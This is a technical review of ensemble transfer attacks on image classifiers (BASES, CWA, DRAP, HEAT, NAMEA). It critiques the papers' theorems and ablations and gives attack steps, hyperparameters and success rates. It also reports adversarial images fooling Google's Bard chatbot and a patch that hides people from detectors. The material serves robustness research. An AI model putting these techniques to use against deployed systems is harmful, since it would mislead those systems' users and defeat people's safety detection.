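BASES averages its 20 surrogates equally for the first query, so the success rate at that query serves as the equal-weights baseline. In a smaller test of 100 images on VGG-19, success rose from 54% at the first query to 96% within 50 queries. On DenseNet-121, equal weights succeeded on 75.5% of images. When Cai and colleagues continued from the failed images with Square Attack, a query method that searches the image directly, the rate reached only 83.8%, with a mean of 24.5 queries. For untargeted attacks, equal weights succeeded on more than 94% of images, so the search could add little.

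BASES outperformed TREMBA partly because it used 20 surrogates, while TREMBA's generator had been trained on only four networks. With the same number of surrogates, BASES was ahead only at low query counts, and TREMBA could overtake it by using more queries. GFCS is the fairer comparison because it had the same 20 surrogates as BASES. The surrogates also included networks from the same families as all three targets in the table: two VGGs, two DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt.

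### How much the weights contribute

Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement over equal weights to the search over weights, but their settings leave the weights almost unchanged. With 20 surrogates, each weight starts at 0.05 and the step $\eta$ is 0.005, so one pass over the surrogates changes each weight by about a tenth. Most attacks end long before that. On DenseNet-121, the success rates and the mean query count imply that images that failed at first needed about four queries in total, and by then the search had adjusted only one or two of the 20 weights. On VGG-19, results were much the same for $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.02, and 0.001 is only 2% of a starting weight.

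Two other things change during the search. The published pseudocode keeps the better image's perturbation along with its weights, so later inner attacks probably continue from that image. After a few queries, the image would then have received 20 or 30 sign steps instead of ten. The attacker also gets several attempts. Small changes in the weights can flip the sign of many near-zero entries in the combined gradient, producing somewhat different images, and the attacker can use the target's answers to choose the best one.

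An experiment on targets that reveal only their final label suggests that repeated attempts matter a great deal. Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, stored the sequence of perturbed images, and sent them one by one to each of six other networks until one fooled it. The weights never adapted to the network under attack, yet success rates came close to 100% on five of the six. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L/16, the rate rose from 18% to 63%. The paper does not include a longer run of the inner attack with equal weights and a query to the target after every ten steps, which would show how much the weights add.

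BASES also worked against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose models and labels were unknown to the attackers. On 100 images with a limit of 12/255, it changed the top label 91% of the time with 2.9 queries on average, whereas the TREMBA paper reported 8 in a similar test. Keeping the query count this low requires heavy computation. With 20 surrogates, each query takes 200 gradient evaluations, or about 18 seconds on the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used. An attack that runs to the 50-query limit takes about 10,000 evaluations.

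## The Common Weakness Attack: steps that align gradients in flat regions

BASES uses the target's answers to choose between images. Without those answers, an attacker needs some other sign that an image will transfer. The Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, looks for images around which the losses are flat and every surrogate has an optimum nearby. They call such an image a common weakness of the models. (These are the researchers who criticised SVRE's reasoning, not the group behind AdaEA.)

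### Flatness and distance to the optima

Let $x$ be an adversarial image and $p_i$ the nearest image at which model $i$'s loss $J_i$ reaches a local maximum. The gradient is zero at $p_i$, so a second-order expansion around it has no linear term:

$$J_i(x)\approx J_i(p_i)-\tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

As in the analysis of SVRE, $H_i$ is the negative Hessian, here taken at $p_i$. The last term is how far the loss is below its maximum. Suppose a target's optimum lies 0.5 units from the adversarial image. If the curvature is 8, the loss is ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 1 below its maximum. If the curvature is 1, it is only 0.125 below.

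An attacker wants a high average of $J_i(x)$ over all the models they might face, and could raise it by finding higher maxima or by reducing the shortfall. Chen and colleagues concentrate on the shortfall because they argue that the local optima of neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. But the results they cite concern a network's weights during training and may not hold for an image. The expansion also allows $p_i$ to lie outside the limit $\epsilon$, which the attack cannot exceed.

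Their first theorem splits the shortfall into two factors:

$$\mathbb E\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\cdot\mathbb E\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

The Frobenius norm $\|H_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$, and a small value means the loss is flat. The split requires sharpness and distance to be uncorrelated across models. The theorem assumes zero covariance between $\|H_i\|_F$ and $\|x-p_i\|_2$, but the proof needs zero covariance between $\|H_i\|_F$ and the squared distance $\|x-p_i\|_2^2$.

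The bound can fail without this assumption. Suppose each image has a single colour value and two models have curvatures 1 and 9. If their squared distances to their optima are also 1 and 9, respectively, the left side is (1 + 81)/2 = 41 and the right side is 5 × 5 = 25. If the distances are swapped, so that the sharper model has the nearer optimum, the left side is 9 and the bound holds.

The second case is more natural, because the expansion links curvature to the distance from the optimum through the gradient at $x$, $g_i=-H_i(x-p_i)$. With one colour value and curvature $h$, the distance is $|g|/h$ and the shortfall is $g^2/(2h)$. Among models with gradients of equal length, the sharper ones have nearer optima, so the covariance is negative and the bound still holds. But halving the curvature at the same gradient doubles the shortfall, so a flatter loss helps only if the gradient also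 becomes smaller.

### From distance to dot products

The attacker does not know the optima $p_i$, so Chen and colleagues replace the distance with something they can compute. For $K$ surrogates, their second theorem states that

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|x-p_i\|_2^2\ \le\ -\frac{2M}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j<i}g_i\cdot g_j$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$. Larger dot products between the surrogates' gradients would thus guarantee nearer optima.

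This cannot be true at every image. The left side is an average of squared distances, so it is never negative, but the right side is negative when the surrogates' gradients agree and their dot products add up to a positive number.

The proof in the paper's appendix contains the missing condition. It starts from $x-p_i=-H_i^{-1}g_i$, which gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|x-p_i\|_2^2\ \le\ M\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|g_i\|_2^2\ =\ M\Big[\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K}g_i\Big\|_2^2-2\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j<i}g_i\cdot g_j\Big]$$

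The proof then sets the summed gradient to zero, because it takes $x$ to be the optimum of the ensemble. The theorem follows under this condition, but the statement in the main text omits the condition.

At such an optimum, the surrogates' gradients sum to zero. With two surrogates, the gradients are opposite, with a cosine of −1, unless both are zero. For $K$ nonzero gradients of equal length, the average cosine is $-1/(K-1)$. The average dot product can then rise only if the gradients become shorter, and it reaches its maximum of zero when every gradient vanishes. The theorem therefore supports shortening every surrogate's gradient.

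During the attack the summed gradient is usually not zero, so only the bound with $M\sum_i\|g_i\|_2^2$ still applies. This bound depends only on the gradients' lengths, so it stays at $2M$ if two gradients of length 1 turn from orthogonal to parallel. The theorem therefore does not justify aligning gradients at this stage, let alone maximising their cosine, which ignores length. Yang and colleagues' bound on transfer, which rises with gradient similarity, is a better justification, although it concerns a surrogate and a target.

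Chen and colleagues also argue that if the surrogates' optima lie close together, the targets' optima should too. Their proof assumes that each model's optimum is drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. This is a strong assumption if the surrogates are all CNNs and the target is a ViT.

### The attack step by step

One outer step of CWA with momentum (MI-CWA) runs as follows.

1. Compute the ensemble gradient $\bar g$ from averaged logits at the current image $x_t$, and take a small step against it, which weakens the attack:

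$$x^0=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t-r\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\bar g)\}$$

2. Visit each surrogate $k$ once. Divide its gradient by its length, add the result to an inner running sum and move the trial image along that sum:

$$\hat m\leftarrow\mu\,\hat m+\frac{g_k(x^{k-1})}{\|g_k(x^{k-1})\|_2},\qquad x^k=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x^{k-1}+\beta\,\hat m\}$$

3. Add the total displacement to an outer running sum and move the real image:

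$$G_{t+1}=\mu\,G_t+(x^K-x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})\}$$

Like SVRE, the attack updates a trial image before it updates the real one. In each outer step, it computes two gradients per surrogate, one for the reverse step and one on the trial path, twice as many as plain averaging.

The reverse step comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for training networks. To first order, the ensemble gradient after this step is

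$$\bar g\big(x_t-r\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g)\big)\ \approx\ \bar g-r\,\nabla\|\bar g\|_1$$

The second term steers the image towards places where the ensemble gradient is small, whereas SVRE's look-ahead favours places where it is long.

A small ensemble gradient does not guarantee that each surrogate's loss is flat. If two surrogates have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-0.9,\,0)$, their mean is only $(0.05,\,0)$, but both losses are steep. The theorem concerns the flatness of individual models, but Chen and colleagues apply the reverse step to the ensemble so that they can compute in parallel and average the logits.

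### Why visiting surrogates in turn rewards agreement

They call the inner loop the cosine similarity encourager (CSE) and base it on the work of Nichol, Achiam and Schulman. Leave out momentum, clipping and the division by length, and consider two surrogates. The first step moves the image by $\beta g_1$. At the new image, the second surrogate's gradient is approximately $g_2+\beta\,(\nabla^2J_2)\,g_1$, so the two steps together move the image by

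$$\beta\,(g_1+g_2)+\beta^2\,(\nabla^2J_2)\,g_1$$

The reverse order gives the same expression with the indices exchanged. Since $\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)=(\nabla^2J_1)\,g_2+(\nabla^2J_2)\,g_1$, the average over both orders is

$$\beta\,(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The first term is what plain averaging would give. The second moves the image towards places where the gradients have a larger dot product. With more surrogates, each pair adds one such term. SVRE's look-ahead also contained the terms $g_i\cdot g_i$, which move the image towards places where individual surrogates have a steeper loss. Visiting every surrogate exactly once avoids these terms.

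An example with three colour values $a$, $b$ and $c$ shows the effect. Let the two losses be

$$J_1=a+c\,(1-b),\qquad J_2=a-c\,(1-b)$$

At the starting image, where all three values are zero, the surrogates' gradients are $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$. They agree in $a$ but have opposite signs in $c$. The value $b$ affects neither loss yet, but it controls how strongly the gradients disagree. Two steps of size 0.1 along the mean gradient lead to $(0.2,\,0,\,0)$, so plain averaging does not change $b$.

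A step of size 0.1 along the first surrogate's gradient leads to $(0.1,\,0,\,0.1)$. There the second surrogate's gradient is $(1,\,0.1,\,-1)$, and a step of the same size along it leads to $(0.2,\,0.01,\,0)$. Taking the steps in the opposite order leads to the same point. The moves along $c$ cancel, but $b$ increases slightly, which brings the two gradients closer. The outer update then uses only signs, so $b$ moves as far as $a$. At $b=0.5$, the cosine between the gradients rises from 0 to 0.6.

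With the division by length, the second term approximately follows the gradient of the cosine. Chen and colleagues prove this for very small $\beta$, after dropping a term that contains the matrix of pairwise products of a gradient's entries. Their justification for dropping it is weak, because they use a heat map to show that the identity matrix minus these products still looks like the identity, and the products are tiny for any normalised gradient with 150,528 entries. A better justification is that the surrogates' gradients are usually almost orthogonal, which makes the dropped term small relative to the one kept.

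The published algorithm also departs from the proof. It lists the surrogates in a fixed order, while the proof averages over orders. Its step size of $\beta=50$ is also large. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, one step along a normalised gradient has a root-mean-square size of about 33/255 before clipping, twice the perturbation limit. As with SVRE, the expansion therefore shows only a possible mechanism.

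### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images common in this field, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten outer steps. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets with between 18 and 101 layers and two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer XCiT-S12. The 31 targets were 16 ordinary networks, eight adversarially trained ones and seven other defences. Six of those seven defences protect a ResNet-50, an architecture also used in the surrogates.

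The clearest comparison of the two parts comes from an appendix experiment that removes the momentum of MI-FGSM from the paper's own attacks. The table gives average success rates for each group of targets.

| Attack | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging with I-FGSM | 69.8% | 29.8% | 88.6% |
| Plain averaging with MI-FGSM | 82.1% | 37.2% | 87.2% |
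| Reverse step only | 84.1% | 36.5% | 91.0% |
| Sequential steps only | 89.7% | 73.6% | 91.0% |
| Both (CWA) | 85.2% | 76.5% | 83.5% |

On adversarially trained targets, the sequential steps account for almost all of the gain. The reverse step alone does slightly worse there than plain averaging with momentum. Adding it to the sequential steps gains 2.9 points on these targets but loses 4.5 on ordinary networks and 7.5 on the other defences.

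With momentum, the two parts work better together. MI-CWA, which combines them, has nearly the same success rate as sequential steps alone on most targets, for example 73.6% and 73.5% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. On the ordinary CNN MNasNet, the rate was 88.8% for plain averaging, 94.3% with the reverse step, 99.1% with sequential steps and 98.7% with both. Chen and colleagues write that combining the parts improves success further, but differences this small barely support the claim.

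Success rates can differ more in a run with a limit of 4/255. On the 16 ordinary networks, plain averaging with momentum succeeded on 52.4% of images on average. Adding the reverse step raised this to 59.2%, adding sequential steps raised it to 61.7%, and the full attack, which uses both, reached 59.1%. On the adversarially trained networks, sequential steps alone reached 35.9% and the full attack 35.8%. An attacker could apparently skip the reverse step, and the gradient evaluations it needs, with little or no drop in success rate.

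### How much the gradients align

CWA is one of the few attacks in this line whose designers measured whether it makes gradients agree better. The average cosine similarity between surrogates' gradients rose from 0.185 under plain averaging with momentum to 0.193 under MI-CWA. It also rose from 0.024 to 0.032 between surrogates and targets, and from 0.061 to 0.076 among targets.

The average for the surrogates probably includes each model's cosine with itself, which is always 1. Six of the 36 pairings of the six surrogates match a model with itself, and these add 0.167 to the average. Without them, the average would have risen from 0.022 to 0.032. These values are very close to those between surrogates and targets, and similar to those that Liu and colleagues found for ordinary networks.

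All three averages moved in the intended direction, but the gradients remained almost orthogonal. An increase of about 0.01 in the cosine is unlikely to explain a success rate twice as high on adversarially trained targets. The measurement also compares only plain averaging with the full attack, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the sequential steps.

To examine flatness, Chen and colleagues started from a finished adversarial image, continued the attack on each adversarially trained target until they found an optimum, and plotted the loss along the path. The curves were flatter under MI-CWA than under plain averaging, and the optima were closer together. These plots support their description of the finished images, but not the claim that flatness caused the transfer, since most of the improvement in the ablation came from aligning gradients.

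### Dependence on robust surrogates

Two of the six surrogates were adversarially trained, and some of the targets were closely related to them. For instance, the XCiT-M12 and XCiT-L12 targets are larger versions of the XCiT-S12 surrogate from the same source. In another appendix experiment, Chen and colleagues kept only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates. The table compares the two runs on four adversarially trained targets.

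| Target | Six surrogates: plain averaging → MI-CWA | Four ordinary ResNets: plain averaging → MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.4 → 73.6% | 34.1 → 35.7% |
| XCiT-M12 | 22.8 → 77.8% | 18.5 → 21.2% |
| XCiT-L12 | 19.8 → 71.7% | 16.3 → 18.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.5 → 79.1% | 38.6 → 38.2% |

Nearly all the gain disappears without the robust surrogates. With ordinary ResNets as surrogates, the average over all eight adversarially trained targets rose only from 34.8% to 36.7%, while a single step of FGSM reached 36.0%.

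Still, robust surrogates are not enough by themselves. Under plain averaging, adding the two robust networks to the four ResNets raised the average on these targets by only 2.4 points, to 37.2%. CWA benefits far more from the robust networks, and its gain also extends to Inception-ResNet-v2, whose architecture is not among the surrogates.

Chen and colleagues say this happens because the other surrogates overwhelm the information from the one that resembles the target, whereas CWA finds a weakness common to all of them. The division by length may be a simpler explanation. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the image, so its gradients tend to be short. If six surrogates have orthogonal gradients, four of length 10 and two of length 1, the mean gradient has a cosine of 0.50 with each long gradient and 0.05 with each short one. Dividing every gradient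 by its length first makes the cosine 0.41 with all six.

Bui and colleagues observed this imbalance when an ordinary network was combined with two adversarially trained ones. Normalising the gradients before averaging them would correct it without sequential steps. Testing that attack would show how much the sequential steps contribute, but Chen and colleagues compare CWA with averaged logits and do not report this test.

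In the run with four ResNets, where all surrogates were similar, CWA raised average success on twelve ordinary CNN targets from 85.9% under plain averaging to 95.0%. On three ordinary transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-S and MaxViT-T, it lowered average success from 58.3% to 53.1%. With six surrogates, including the XCiT, sequential steps had improved success on ViT-B/16 by about 30 points. If only CNNs contribute to the search, the weakness they share may be one that transformers lack.

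The pattern is similar with the surrogates that Dong and colleagues had used, three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152. Success rose by about 12 points on ordinary CNNs, but only from 34.9% to 37.3% on the adversarially trained targets and by little more than one point on the three transformers.

CWA can also make a strong base attack worse. With four ResNet surrogates, SSA, which varies an image's frequency content before computing gradients, fooled the adversarially trained targets on an average of 49.2% of images. Adding CWA lowered this to 44.9%. Chen and colleagues write that the combination still beats the other attacks in this setting, which is true for most ordinary networks but not for these targets.

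They also applied the method outside image classification. They trained a printed-style patch that hides people from object detectors, using YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as surrogates. On six other detectors, average precision was 37.4% with a patch from averaged losses and 12.4% with one from CWA, where lower precision means a stronger attack. On Google's chatbot Bard, with 100 images and a limit of 32/255, SSA alone caused 20 wrong descriptions, and SSA combined with CWA caused 28.

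### Flat regions over two hundred surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, keep the emphasis on flatness but drop the assumption that surrogates and targets come from the same distribution. Let $R_T(x)$ be the expected failure of an adversarial image on the targets, and $R_S(x)$ its average failure on the $K$ surrogates in use. Their bound has the form

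$$R_T(x)\ \le\ R_S(x)+\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}R_S(x+\delta)-R_S(x)\Big]+\frac{1}{c_1}D+c_2\,\tau+C_K$$

The bracket measures sharpness, the most that a small change $\delta$ can weaken the attack. $D$ is the discrepancy between the distributions of surrogates and targets, measured only on images whose expected failure over the surrogate distribution is at most $\tau$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ balance these two terms. $C_K$ accounts for the limited number of surrogates and shrinks as $K$ grows.

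Unlike CWA's second theorem, this bound does not require the image to be an optimum and contains no dot products. But an attacker cannot calculate $D$, because it depends on the unseen targets. In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest difference between average failure on targets and on surrogates over all the images considered. By definition, this is at least as large as the difference at any one of those images. The bound therefore shows which factors matter, including good surrogate coverage, but does not predict a success rate.

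Their attack, DRAP, follows this list. Zheng and colleagues start with five networks: an ordinary ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and XCiT-S. They train each for 40 more epochs at a fairly high learning rate and save a copy after every epoch, which yields 200 surrogates. The attack then uses one surrogate at a time:

1. Find a small change to the image that weakens the attack on this surrogate, using five steps. (The first five rounds through the architectures skip this step.)
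2. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the weakened image and add it to a running sum.
3. Return to the unweakened image, move it along the sign of the sum, and go on to the next surrogate.

Each surrogate gets its own reverse step here. CWA's shared reverse step can miss steep losses when the surrogates' gradients cancel, and separate steps avoid this.

The table shows average success rates on 31 targets with a limit of 4/255. "Transformers" includes some related architectures. Zheng and colleagues built the variants Flat-RAP and Flat-CWA for comparison. Both use the 200 surrogates and a shared reverse step. Flat-RAP then updates the image with the surrogates' joint gradient, computed in batches, while Flat-CWA updates it with one surrogate after another.

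| Attack | Surrogates | Ordinary CNNs | Ordinary transformers | Adversarially trained CNNs | Adversarially trained transformers | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging with MI-FGSM | 5 | 55.1% | 23.2% | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.1% |
| CWA | 5 | 59.6% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Flat-RAP | 200 | 77.4% | 47.0% | 19.9% | 14.3% | 43.9% |
| Flat-CWA | 200 | 80.2% | 39.0% | 23.9% | 19.8% | 44.9% |
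| DRAP without the reverse step | 200 | 77.7% | 36.3% | 24.1% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| DRAP | 200 | 80.3% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% | 46.2% |

With the same five surrogates, CWA did better than SVRE (26.6% over all targets) and AdaEA (31.6%), which confirms that it is a strong way to combine a small ensemble. Most of DRAP's lead over CWA comes from the additional surrogates, since DRAP is 9.1 points ahead even without its reverse step, and so without any search for flatness. The reverse step adds about 2.5 points. Giving each surrogate its own reverse step instead of a shared one adds 1.3 points over Flat-CWA.

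Flatness and sequential steps help against different targets. The reverse step raises DRAP's success by 6.3 points on ordinary transformers but by less than one point on either group of adversarially trained targets. Flat-CWA beats Flat-RAP by 4.0 and 5.5 points on the adversarially trained groups but trails it by 8.0 on ordinary transformers. The two variants share their surrogates and reverse step, which suggests that the sequential updates cause the difference. This doesn't prove that alignment is the reason, because Flat-CWA also takes a sign step for each surrogate. That step gives networks with short gradients as much influence as the others, much as CWA does by dividing each gradient by its length.

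Similar results are possible without extra copies of surrogates. SIA, which applies random transformations to different parts of the image, averaged 45.1% over all targets with only the five original networks. It did far better than CWA on ordinary networks but worse on adversarially trained ones. SIA averaged 48.7% when combined with CWA and 51.1% when combined with DRAP.

Zheng and colleagues also removed one type of surrogate at a time from DRAP. Without ordinary CNNs, success on ordinary CNN targets fell by 32.5 points. Success on adversarially trained CNNs fell by only 1.2 points without surrogates of that type, and success on adversarially trained transformers fell by 3.6 without theirs, but in each case the other adversarially trained type remained among the surrogates. They found that surrogates of one training type had little effect on targets of the other, and advise attackers who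 can use only a few surrogates to mix ordinary and adversarially trained networks before mixing CNNs and transformers.

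## HEAT and NAMEA: extracting a direction that different architectures share

An ensemble of dissimilar surrogates represents more kinds of target model, but its gradients are harder to combine into one step. HEAT and NAMEA are recent attacks designed for ensembles of CNNs and ViTs. HEAT searches for directions that several gradients contribute to, while NAMEA adds gradients from parts of the image that a surrogate normally ignores. Both papers use AdaEA's default surrogates, two CNNs and two small ViTs, so their results are partly comparable.

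### A consensus direction from singular value decomposition

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, introduced HEAT. At the current image, the attack stacks the gradients of the $K$ surrogates as the rows of a matrix $G$ and applies singular value decomposition:

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_i^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(g_k\cdot v_i)^2$$

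Each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1 in the space of images, orthogonal to the others. The list $u_i$ has one entry per surrogate, and $\sigma_i u_i$ gives the rate at which each surrogate's loss rises along $v_i$. The leading direction $v_1$ has the largest possible singular value $\sigma_1$, and the later ones follow in descending order. HEAT keeps the first $r$ directions, where $r$ is the smallest number whose singular values make up 70% of the total, and adds them:

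$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i v_i$$

A step along the sign of $d$ produces a trial image.

Take three gradients of length 1, two of them similar and the third orthogonal to both:

$$g_1=(0.96,\ 0.28,\ 0),\qquad g_2=(0.96,\ -0.28,\ 0),\qquad g_3=(0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The singular values are 1.36, 1.00 and 0.40, with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The leading direction accounts for 49% of the total and the first two for 86%, so HEAT keeps the first two.

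| Direction | Cosine with $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Cosine with $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient, (0.64, 0, 0.33) | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Leading direction, (1, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| HEAT's sum, (1.36, 0, 1.00) | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The leading direction follows the two similar models and completely excludes the dissimilar one. HEAT's sum includes the dissimilar model and gives it more weight than the mean does, because a group of $n$ identical gradients counts $n$ times in the mean but only $\sqrt n$ times in HEAT's sum. In this example, though, the mean and HEAT's sum have the same signs, so they would give the same sign step.

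HEAT does not normalise the gradients, so the odd model loses this protection if its gradient is short. If $g_3$ has length 0.3 instead of 1, its direction falls to third place, and HEAT keeps only $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. This discards $g_3$ entirely but keeps $(0,1,0)$, the direction along which the two similar models disagree.

### The missing sign

A singular vector has no natural sign, since reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the decomposition unchanged. One choice raises the losses and the other lowers them, and Ma and colleagues give no rule for choosing. An obvious remedy would be to orient each $v_i$ so that its dot product with the mean gradient is positive. The mean is itself a weighted sum of the same directions:

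$$\bar g=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i\,s_i\,v_i$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of the entries of $u_i$. This factor supplies the correct sign and is zero for a direction along which the surrogates' losses rise and fall by equal amounts. HEAT leaves it out. For such a direction even the obvious remedy fails, because its dot product with the mean is zero.

These directions could make up most of HEAT's sum in practice. Suppose four gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.03 between every pair, close to the values that Liu and colleagues measured for CNNs. The singular values are then 1.04 for the direction of the mean and 0.98 for each of three directions of pure disagreement. HEAT keeps three of these four directions, and its sum has a cosine of 0.60 with the mean gradient. The trial step can even lower some surrogates' losses, whereas a small step along the direction from multiple-gradient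 descent would not lower any of them.

A wrong sign does less damage than one might expect, because $d$ decides only where HEAT computes its final gradients. The real image then moves along the sign of

$$g=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^{coh}\,w_k^{div}\,\nabla J_k(x^{trial})$$

If the trial step happens to weaken the attack, it resembles the reverse step in CWA. A surrogate that the decomposition dropped still contributes its gradient here, so its influence depends on the two weights.

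### Coherence and diversity weights

Ma and colleagues borrow the two weights from domain generalisation, the study of how to train models that work on kinds of data they have not seen. They describe the first, $w^{coh}$, as coherence within a model, but its formula measures how well a step on one surrogate transfers to the others, much as AdaEA's ratio does. With $s_{k,i}$ again standing for the loss of surrogate $k$ after a trial step along surrogate $i$'s gradient, and leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero,

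$$w_i^{coh}\ \propto\ \sum_{k\ne i}\frac{\log s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

HEAT divides these values by their sum. This can produce bad weights because the logarithm is negative whenever a loss is below 1. In the invented example used for AdaEA's ratio, surrogate C's step transferred best. The printed formula gives A, B and C weights of 0.68, 0.67 and −0.35, so the attack would subtract the most useful gradient. If every loss is below 1, as is common at the start of an attack, all the weights are positive, but the surrogate whose step transfers worst gets the largest weight. The experiments may have used a different formula.

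The diversity weight, $w^{div}$, uses the surrogates' losses and gradients at the trial image. HEAT computes each surrogate's average cosine with the others and takes its reciprocal. It converts these reciprocals and the losses into shares of their totals, $a_k$ and $l_k$, which a temperature setting can sharpen or flatten. Surrogates with a low entropy get more weight:

$$w_k^{div}\ \propto\ \frac{1}{-l_k\log l_k-a_k\log a_k}$$

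The reciprocal gives the odd model a larger factor, but the accompanying text states that a better-aligned model gets the larger one. The entropy reduces the effect of this contradiction, since $-a\log a$ is small for shares near 0 and near 1. Suppose the odd model in the three-gradient example has a cosine of 0.1 with each of the others, all losses are equal and the temperature is 1. Its diversity weight is then 0.35 under the formula and 0.38 under the description, compared with 0.33 for equal weighting. Either way, HEAT gives the odd model only slightly more diversity weight than the others, and the coherence weight may cancel this advantage.

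### What HEAT gains, and from which surrogates

Ma and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps of 0.8/255. The targets were the same four CNNs and four ViTs as in AdaEA's main experiments. They compared HEAT with plain averaging, SVRE and AdaEA, but not with SMER or CWA. These are the average success rates for each family of targets:

| Data set | Targets | Plain averaging | SVRE | AdaEA | HEAT |
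|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNNs | 16.5% | 29.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViTs | 9.5% | 17.9% | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CNNs | 60.6% | 56.3% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViTs | 45.9% | 47.0% | 58.4% | 65.1% |
| ImageNet | CNNs | 24.2% | 30.0% | 42.8% | 47.5% |
| ImageNet | ViTs | 12.5% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 40.7% |

On the two CIFAR sets, HEAT's lead over AdaEA comes almost entirely from ViT targets, and on CIFAR-100 HEAT does worse than plain averaging against CNNs. Its lead also shrinks with stronger base attacks. On CIFAR-10, HEAT beat the best competing method by 10.7 points with I-FGSM, but by only 2.6 with MI-FGSM and 3.7 with DI²-FGSM.

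Differences of a few points may not be reliable. The paper appears to report the same CIFAR-10 test with I-FGSM twice. HEAT beats AdaEA on ResNet-50 by 39.17% to 33.58% in the main results, but AdaEA wins by 56.22% to 46.47% in the comparison of base attacks. Ma and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or report the variation between runs.

In the ablation on CIFAR-10, adding the decomposition to plain averaging raised success on the eight targets from 12.96% to 31.72%. Adding the coherence weight then raised it to 36.70%, and the diversity weight to 40.31%. More than two thirds of the total gain came from the decomposition. But the ablation doesn't include a trial step along the ordinary mean gradient, so it doesn't show how much of the decomposition's effect comes from the consensus direction and how much from looking ahead.

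Another experiment varied the surrogates, with three CNN and three ViT targets:

| Surrogates | CNN targets: plain averaging → HEAT | ViT targets: plain averaging → HEAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3 | 11.26 → 20.13% | 3.31 → 5.36% |
| ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny | 32.79 → 33.67% | 43.68 → 58.18% |
| All four | 17.36 → 35.75% | 9.98 → 46.96% |

Plain averaging over the two ViTs does nearly as well as HEAT with all four surrogates, so an attacker could get most of HEAT's benefit here by leaving out the CNNs. When the CNNs are added to the ensemble, HEAT loses 11 points on ViT targets and gains only 2 on CNN targets. It therefore doesn't find a direction that preserves what each family contributes.

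A simpler account is that HEAT corrects an imbalance between CNN and ViT surrogates. The ablation also gives averages over all CNNs and all ViTs, which seem to include the surrogates. If they do, plain averaging fooled the CNN surrogates on about 61% of images and the ViT surrogates on only 23%. Under HEAT, these rates would be 55% and 74%. Much of HEAT's success on ViT targets could then come from fooling the ViT surrogates more often.

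HEAT calculates the cosines between surrogates at every step, but the paper reports none of them. It therefore gives no evidence that the surrogates agree more after the correction, or that images with higher agreement transfer more often.

### Why NAMEA looks outside the attention area

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) first uses Grad-CAM to locate the regions that each classifier relies on. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the true label's score over each of a layer's feature maps, then sums the maps using these averages as weights. The positive parts of the sum, enlarged to the size of the image, mark the regions that support the label.

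CNNs tend to attend to similar regions, while ViTs often attend to others. When Zou and colleagues covered the area that ResNet-18 attended to with noise, accuracy fell by up to 30% on CNNs but by no more than 10% on ViTs. They concluded that ViTs probably attend to a CNN's non-attention area, and vice versa, so gradients from this area should help an attack transfer between the two families. However, the experiment added noise only to ResNet-18's attention area, so the smaller drop may instead mean that ViTs tolerate noise better wherever it falls.

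### Two trial images and one update

Each of NAMEA's ten outer steps works with two trial images, $a$ and $b$:

1. Start both as copies of the current image.
2. Repeat 16 times: pick a surrogate at random, so that each comes up once in every four picks. Find its attention area on $a$. Compute its ordinary gradient on $a$ and move $a$ along the sign. Cover the attention area of $b$ with random noise, compute the same surrogate's gradient on $b$ and move $b$ along the sign.
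3. Combine the last two gradients and move the real image along the sign of the result:

$$g=g_a+(1-m)\odot g_b$$

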